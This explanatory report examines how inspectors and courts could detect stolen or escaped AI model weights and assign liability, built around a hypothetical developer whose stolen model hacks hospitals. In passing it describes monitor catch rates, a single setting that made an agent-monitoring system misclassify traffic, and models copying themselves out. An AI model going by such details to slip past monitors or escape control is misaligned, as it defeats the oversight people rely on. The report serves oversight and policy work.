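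There is no published catch rate for stolen weights. The closest figures are for monitors that watch AI agents for misbehaviour. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80 per cent. Axios reported that Anthropic also ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks it had built to be hard to spot. Half were never caught and eight were caught every time, so the average catch rate on that set was between 23 and 47 per cent. These figures are a reason to take a catch rate of 40 per cent seriously, but they don't estimate the rate for stolen weights, because an audit would have different evidence to work with.

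The starting figure of 2 per cent matters just as much, and nobody has a good basis for it. If the inspector had started from 20 per cent, the chance that a copy had left would be 2.4 per cent after a clean audit at the higher catch rate and 13 per cent at the lower one. The risk also builds up over time. If each year starts at 2 per cent and each annual audit covers only its own year, then after five clean audits the chance that a copy left at some point is about 1 per cent at the higher catch rate and about 6 per cent at the lower one.

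Repeating the search in the same logs adds little, because an edit that hid a departure from the first inspector will also hide it from the second. A record that the thief could not reach is far more useful. For example, Alder's internet provider counts the total traffic leaving the building. If checking that count would catch half the departures Alder's own logs miss, the remaining chance falls from 1.2 to about 0.6 per cent. Alder could also send its logs, as it writes them, to an outside body that can add entries but not change them.

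Audits raise false alarms. If copies left the developer's control in 2 per cent of years, and an audit caught 90 per cent of those cases but also raised an alarm in 5 per cent of the other years, only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be real. An alarm should lead to an investigation, but treating it as proof of a breach would usually be a mistake.

### Recognising a copy found elsewhere

A copy may also turn up outside Alder, on a seized server or behind an unfamiliar online service. One confirmed copy settles the question against Alder, but someone must first show that it is Alder's model. A matching hash is enough if the file is unchanged. If the file has been changed, or investigators can only query the model remotely, they need methods that tolerate differences from the original.

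Models answer in slightly different ways, and software can learn the differences. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, sent models a fixed set of about eight questions and trained a classifier on the answers. It identified the right version out of 42 more than 95 per cent of the time. But it was choosing from a known list, whereas an inspector would have to decide whether an unknown system is one particular model or something else.

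Inspectors could also get far more false matches than real ones. Suppose they query 1,000 services, one of which runs the stolen model, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. They would get about 50 false matches and one real one. A test with that error rate can help inspectors decide which services to investigate, but it cannot justify shutting down a service.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that compares many answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could have come from the same source. With about ten answers to each question, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or fine-tuning, 77 per cent of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, which is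 good evidence that hosts alter models routinely. A thief could also make a stolen copy fail the test by compressing it, so a failed match doesn't rule out that a host is running the stolen model.

Comparing the weights is more reliable, if investigators can get them. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to the original's, while models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated weights. A thief can disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers, so *HuRef* (Zeng et al., 2023) compares quantities that stay the same after reordering.

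Looser statistical resemblances between models are easy to dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI said that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a 0.927 correlation between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. A correlation like that means little until someone has measured how often unrelated models score as high.

Developers can make stolen copies of their models easier to recognize by planting a mark before the theft. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, and the reply generally survived later fine-tuning. An unrelated model would hardly ever give that reply by chance, so a model that does is very likely a copy. The developer has to keep the prompt secret, but using it in public reveals it.

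If every copy carries the same mark, investigators can tell which model a seized file contains but not where the file came from. Alder could instead give each site, the partner and the customer a differently marked copy. If the seized file carried the customer's mark, investigators would know to start with the customer, although a thief might have broken into the customer's machines without its knowledge.

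Methods that rely on a model's answers work only if investigators can query the copy. If the thief runs the copy in secret, investigators have only what the model's agents left in their victims' logs, which may be little more than a string of ordinary commands.

### The proposed inspectors

Legislators and researchers have proposed several kinds of inspector, and most of the proposals date from the second half of 2026.

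| Proposal | Who inspects | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a company confirms that it has obeyed an order | Bill |
| SB 813 (California) | Private organisations that the state certifies | When a developer chooses | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Independent verifiers | At every stage of training, development and use | Recommendations to the governor |
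| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Licensed private verifiers | Continuously, with reports at least twice a year | Federal bill |
| Embedded assessments | Outside evaluators such as METR | Continuously, with public reports each quarter | Voluntary, after two pilots |

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify a company's confirmation that it has carried out a shutdown order "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". After an order, the company must preserve its telemetry, which is data that the machines report automatically. These methods give the Secretary a strong way to check that the copies covered by the order have stopped.

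The mandatory audit applies only after a shutdown order and the company's confirmation that it has complied, so a company that reported partial compliance, as Alder would have to, might never trigger it. The bill does not require anyone to test the switch beforehand, when finding a fault would do little harm. Nor does it require anyone to check the list of copies or search for copies that have left the company's control. The Secretary could fill some of these gaps by using the bill's general power to demand documents and testimony and to conduct investigations.

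California has put more thought into routine checks. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which outside bodies certified by the state, called independent verification organisations, check AI developers' safety measures. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, these bodies must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

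Nine days after signing SB 813, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked for advice on going further. One option was a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by a verification organisation. Another was to place verifiers inside developers' offices. The resulting recommendations, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include verified shutdown protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. Verified protocols would address the main weakness of the House bill, since a verifier could run drills all year. These are still only recommendations, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verifiers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that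 the choices California makes now will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Embedded assessors would have the best access of any inspectors on the list, because they would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee who does similar safety work. In March 2026, a METR staff member with this kind of access spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found a fault that an outsider would almost certainly have missed. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the traffic was much less likely to be checked. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to start with internal AI agents and later cover the security of model weights, where assessors could test all three of Alder's claims.

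Access was still patchy in practice. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. An inspector would need that kind of data to check Alder's claim that nothing had left.

Independence is the weak point of the voluntary schemes. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, but a company that invites inspectors can also stop inviting them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, with only a narrow right for developers to redact sensitive details. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. That may help persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would ruin an audit's value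 as evidence of compliance. If developers can bury bad results, the public will see clean audits from careful companies and learn little about the rest. Inspectors may also hope to work for the companies they inspect. A waiting period before they can take a job in the industry would help, and American bank examiners already face a one-year wait in some cases.

Under mandatory schemes, developers can't opt out of inspection, but they may still be able to choose their inspector. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Verifiers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI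 testing centre. The article defends the use of private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, so a government laboratory would have nothing to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also favours private auditors over company self-assessment or government alone.

Predicting whether a new model will be dangerous requires new science, but other checks can use existing methods. A government inspector could start timing shutdowns next month with a clock and a customer account. Reconciling lists of files is ordinary work for accountants, and looking for traces of a break-in is ordinary work for security investigators, although few of them have seen an AI company's systems from the inside.

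The shortage of people is still serious. Most expertise on the safety of advanced AI sits inside the companies that build it, according to Fortune (2026), and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is not yet a body of certified assessors. Money is short too. METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to help read about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the July incident, and computing for six days on site cost roughly $400,000. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Third Way, a Washington think tank, considers too little even for testing models reliably before release. Computing for 40 investigations of that size would exceed the whole budget, even before paying inspectors.

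## How would a court decide whether the duty was broken?

Suppose the police trace the attacks on the hospitals to a rented server and find Alder's stolen model on it. The hosting company switches the server off on 20 May, ten days after the first attack. The state then sues Alder for the $40 million the hospitals have spent on repairs. SB 1047 would have allowed such a suit. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the Attorney General could have asked a court for damages to redress the harm from a violation.

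On 4 March, Alder's storage system recorded a delivery of the complete weights to a machine at Site 2, through the account of a contractor who had left in January. On 6 March, an alarm reported an unusual amount of outgoing data. The engineer on duty thought the data was a backup and closed the alarm. Nobody at Alder connected the two events until the police called on 20 May.

### Whose model is it, and who lost it?

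In a civil case, the state normally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The thief has fine-tuned the model for hacking, so the file no longer matches Alder's exactly. But its weights are still close to Alder's, and it gives the secret reply that Alder planted during training. This evidence is enough to show that the model came from Alder. Alder can still argue that a modified copy is no longer legally its model.

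SB 1047 treated a modified copy as a derivative of the original until someone did enough fine-tuning to count as the developer of a new model. A thief with one rented server would fall far short of that amount. The AI Kill Switch Act does not define copies or derivatives, so Alder would have slightly more room to argue that the thief's version is a different model, but its abilities would still come from the computing Alder paid for.

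Alder would have a better argument if the thief had trained a second, smaller model on the stolen model's answers, a method called distillation, and then deleted the original. The second model might hack just as well, but it would contain none of Alder's weights, so a duty about copies of weights would not cover it.

Alder marked each copy differently, and the seized file carries Site 2's mark, which matches the log. If it had carried the customer's mark, the state would have had to show that Alder was careless in choosing or supervising the customer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Yale law article, compares two such cases. In one, a developer licenses its weights to a university, which fine-tunes them badly and harms a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the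 university. In the other, a developer gives a copy to an outside tester whose staff include a criminal, and proper checks would have revealed this. That developer can be liable for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

The licence could settle how Alder and the customer share the cost, and the lawyer Monique Bhargava recommended such contract terms in TechTarget. But the hospitals never signed the licence, so it would not limit their claims.

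### When did Alder know?

A court would probably find that Alder learned of the theft on 20 May but should have discovered it on 6 March. The state will argue that Alder knew of the theft on 6 March, because the law generally treats what employees learn at work as known to the company. But the engineer learned only that a lot of data had gone out.

Which date matters depends on the duty. The House bill gives a company 15 days from when it "becomes aware" of an incident to report it, so a rule worded like that would give Alder until 4 June. Under a duty of reasonable care, the court would look at what Alder could have done from 6 March, such as warning hosting companies in the 65 days before the first attack.

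What a developer should have foreseen also changes with events. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026), a barristers' commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face, suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent the first time if nobody could reasonably have seen the flaw in its software. After so much publicity, a second escape of the same kind would be much easier to call foreseeable.

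### Did the lapse cause the attacks?

The state must show that Alder's carelessness led to the harm, not only that Alder was careless and its model did the damage. If the thief also had a current employee's password, closing the contractor's account would not have prevented the theft.

The state must also show that the thief could not have done the same damage without Alder's model. The SB 1047 summary describes this test as whether the malicious actor could "have just caused the harm anyway". If the thief could have broken into the same hospitals with a model anyone can download, Alder's lapse did not add to what the thief could do.

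Suppose the evidence suggests an 80 per cent chance that closing the account would have stopped the theft, and a 60 per cent chance that the thief could not have managed the attacks with a published model. Each link is more likely than not. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is:

0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

A jury that considers the links one at a time, as jurors usually do, finds for the state. If it multiplied the links' probabilities instead, it would find for Alder. Lawyers have argued about this puzzle for decades.

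Judges also relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, a federal appeals court said that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Leaving old accounts open is careless because it lets thieves in, so this rule would help the state prove the first link, from the carelessness to the theft. It would help less with the second, from the theft to an attack, because stealing a model hardly makes attacks more likely if criminals can download an equally good one.

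### One case under three rules

The law in force when the copy left Alder governs the case. The result depends heavily on which law that is.

| Rule | What the state must prove | Result | Result if the thief had used an unknown software flaw and set off no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure shutdown duty | Alder had no working switch, or a controlled copy kept running after a stop order | Alder wins | Alder wins |
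| Reasonable care | Alder was careless, and this caused the attacks | The state probably wins | Alder probably wins |
| Strict liability for escape | The copy left Alder without permission and caused the attacks | The state wins, unless the theft is an excuse | The same |

The state has no case under the shutdown duty, because Alder's switch passed its drills and every copy Alder controlled would have stopped on command. The open account and the closed alarm are irrelevant to that duty, so the hospitals recover nothing under it.

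Under a reasonable care standard, the trial centres on those two mistakes. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and also give heavy weight to a failure to follow industry standards. Removing the accounts of people who have left is among the most basic security measures, so Alder would struggle to defend its failure to do so, though it could still win if the court found that this failure did not cause the harm.

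Under strict liability, neither mistake matters, and Alder can only argue that the theft excuses it.

### Reservoirs, solvents and bears

The best-known source of strict liability for escapes is Rylands v Fletcher, a case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands and a partner had a reservoir built to supply their cotton mill. Beneath it were five old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. The engineer and contractor had been careless, but the mill owners, who had taken no part in the work and knew of no danger, had not.

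In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable anyway. It approved Justice Blackburn's rule that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Blackburn applied the rule to animals, water, filth and smells, and excused escapes caused by an act of God or the victim's own fault. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which Oxford University Press teaching material explains as special uses that bring increased danger to others.

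Two burst dams had killed about 300 people since the early 1850s, according to UK Human Rights Blog. The judges must have had that risk "vividly in mind", according to a later judgment reproduced by Judy Legal. As the memory faded, courts treated more and more uses of land as natural, and the rule declined "almost to the point of extinction", in the words of Estates Gazette.

Two later House of Lords cases narrowed the rule further. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled in small amounts for years seeped through the ground into a borehole more than a mile away. The tannery won because nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm when the solvent was spilled. By the time anyone understood the danger, the solvent was in the ground beyond the tannery's control, and Lord Goff saw no reason to hold the tannery to more than the ordinary duty of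 care. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe leaked and washed away the bank supporting a gas main. The council won because piping water to a block of flats is an ordinary use of land. The judges kept the rule for exceptional dangers and limited it to damage to land and interests in land, which excludes personal injury.

Alder would probably fail on the *Cambridge Water* point, because a developer that has tested its model's hacking ability can foresee hacking, even if it can't foresee how the model will get out. But *Transco* would help Alder, because an attack on a hospital's computers is not obviously damage to land, and injured patients could not use the *Rylands* rule. The UK Human Rights Blog article suggests that English judges probably wouldn't stretch *Rylands* to cover AI, since negligence already fits most of the reported incidents.

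American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan points out that an activity in common use does not qualify, so the argument for applying strict liability to AI gets weaker as more companies build models that can hack. Law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A legislature would probably have to create that liability.

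The law on wild animals looks closer to the case of a model that acts for itself. Anyone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for what it does, however strong the cage. But under older law, the owner's liability could end when the animal escaped. The *Institutes* of the Roman emperor Justinian (533) gives the example of a bear that escapes and hurts someone. The victim could not sue the former owner, because ownership of a wild animal ended when it got free. A separate Roman edict made it an offence to keep bears and lions near a public road, so the owner could still be liable for having kept the animal there.

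Modern law mostly rejects the Roman answer, but American authorities keep a small part of it. An owner may stop being liable once a native animal has returned to the wild, because a fox that rejoins the local foxes adds little to the existing danger. The same reasoning would excuse a developer that lost a model no more capable than those anyone can download. Under the Roman rule, though, Alder would stop being responsible for its more dangerous model just when that model began to put others at risk.

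A model can be copied, which makes the harm from its escape harder to limit than the harm from escaped water or an escaped tiger. The reservoir in Rylands held a little over four million gallons, which limited what it could flood, and a keeper can recapture a tiger. If Alder's copy spreads to 50 servers, switching off the first one leaves the rest running. Strict liability without a limit could make Alder pay for attacks years later by copies that several thieves had altered in turn. A legislature could end the liability when someone has changed the model enough to make it a new one, or when equally capable models are public.

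Stealing a file also leaves everything Alder brought onto its land where it was. A tiger attacks because of its nature, but this copy attacked hospitals because a thief told it to. The comparison is a much better fit for a model that copied itself out than for a stolen one.

Another Lawfare article objects that strict liability and analogies to wild animals leave the human decisions behind an AI system unexamined. Under that approach, the court in Alder's case would never need to find out why an ex-contractor's account still worked.

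Gabriel Weil, another law professor, defends strict liability for a different reason. He argues that negligence law does not cover harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that building or releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. On that view, the state could argue that Alder should never have kept a model it could not guard. Courts can hear that argument, but the state would have to persuade a jury that a whole business was unreasonable, which is much harder than pointing to one open account.

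### The thief's crime as a defence

Alder will argue that the thief is responsible for the harm. A crime by someone else often relieves the defendant of responsibility, but less often when the defendant should have guarded against that crime.

Two Florida court cases show the difference. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had sent to his workplace. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a research organisation, for failing to secure the bacteria. They answered that they were not liable for a stranger's wrongdoing and had no special relationship with him, according to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). The Florida Supreme Court held that laboratories handling ultra-hazardous materials owe the public a duty of reasonable care to keep others from obtaining them, according to the later appeal decision on FindLaw. The ruling established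 only the duty, so Mrs Stevens still had to prove carelessness and causation. The government settled in 2011.

In the second case, a thief stole a car from King Motor, a dealership, and injured a driver, Demelus, in a crash. The court found for the dealer (Florida Legal Blog, 2010). The dealer had kept its cars secured, and people on public roads already run the risk of an accident. An expert's opinion that the dealer could have had tighter security was not enough to send the case to a jury.

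Alder's model is like anthrax if few other models can do what it does, and like a car if such models are common. Alder also secured its property less well than King Motor did, because it left an account open. The thief's crime would therefore probably not excuse Alder under a reasonable care standard.

The defence that a stranger caused the harm is stronger under *Rylands*. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the occupier was not liable for the flood because a stranger had caused it on purpose. If a legislature copied the *Rylands* rule without removing this defence, its strict liability law might not cover most thefts.

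### Who has to prove what

Alder holds the logs, the alarm records and the only engineers who know how its storage works. Outside experts are scarce, and Ramakrishnan notes that many used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Courts and legislatures have four main ways to make up for this.

When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The inference works only if such accidents usually come from carelessness, and nobody knows whether that is true of stolen weights. Suppose that 80 per cent of developers are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of losing a copy each year, while the rest are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. Among 1,000 developers, 8 careful and 10 careless ones would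 lose a copy in a year, so 56 per cent of those that lost one would be careless. If 90 per cent of developers were careful, the figure would be 36 per cent.

Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person, that alone should let the jury infer that the developer was negligent. This rule suits cases where a model copied itself out, but it is of little use when a person stole the model. Some scholars object that plaintiffs who can rely on an inference have less reason to investigate the company's conduct, so the public learns less. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make injured people responsible for informing the public, and expects them to investigate anyway because proof of bad conduct raises damages. The fairness argument is weaker when the plaintiff is a state, which has public money and a duty to find out what happened.

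A judge could go further and require Alder to prove that it was careful. The European Union's new product liability directive does something similar for products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a defendant facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and if it does not, a court can presume in the claimant's favour. The directive benefits only consumers, so the hospitals could not rely on it. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal with similar rules for all AI harm.

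The objection to shifting the burden of proof is that a careful developer with poor records would lose. If the thief had erased the evidence of how they got in, Alder might have to defend its security without knowing which part had failed. In practice, shifting the burden could come close to strict liability.

**Penalties for destroyed records.** American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. Otherwise the court can only make up for the other side's disadvantage, for example by allowing extra evidence. This protects a company whose logs a thief or an AI agent has erased. But the duty to keep records normally starts only when a party expects a lawsuit. If Alder routinely deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have deleted the entry for 4 March on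 3 May, a week before the first attack, and would face no penalty.

A standing duty to preserve weights and logs would close that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a company to preserve its weights and telemetry only after an emergency order, which in Alder's case would have come too late to save the March logs. But keeping everything creates security and privacy risks. Each stored set of weights is another file that could be stolen, and OpenAI deleted old copies for safety after the July incident. Logs can also contain customers' private conversations. When a federal court made OpenAI keep chat logs for a copyright suit in 2025, the company objected that this broke its privacy commitments.

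A narrower duty would require developers to keep records of who opened the weights and how much data left the network, for perhaps two years. These records contain few private conversations and take up little space. One sealed copy of each model, held by an outside body or in offline storage, would be enough to compare with a seized file. Under the House bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets.

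### Decisions that cannot wait for a trial

A trial over the hospitals' losses could take years. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident justified a shutdown, without first needing a judge's approval. That is defensible when a model is doing more damage every hour, but it makes a quick review afterwards important.

The order stays in force while the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and the Secretary has five days to answer. A company that just meets the bill's revenue threshold would lose about $9.6 million of sales in those seven days. The bill provides no compensation if the order was mistaken.

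The same Secretary who issued the order reconsiders it, so the first independent decision comes from the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. Alder could file there within the bill's 60-day limit without first asking for reconsideration. A company with a strong case might do better to go straight to court, since federal courts usually won't review an order while the agency is reconsidering it at the company's request.

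The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for how closely it must examine the Secretary's decision. Under the general rules for federal agencies, the judges could overturn an order that was arbitrary or went beyond the Secretary's powers. They could also suspend the order while they considered the case, if Alder showed that it was likely to win and would suffer harm that money could not repair. They would also weigh the harm to others and the public interest. Judges with a few days and partly secret evidence would be reluctant to let a model that the government called dangerous be restarted.

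The appeal would be about the order, and another court would decide whether Alder was responsible for the theft. But the appeals court might decide what "of such covered entity" means, and so whether an order can cover a copy in a thief's hands. The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Congress could still amend the bill to clarify the phrase before a court has to interpret it in an emergency.
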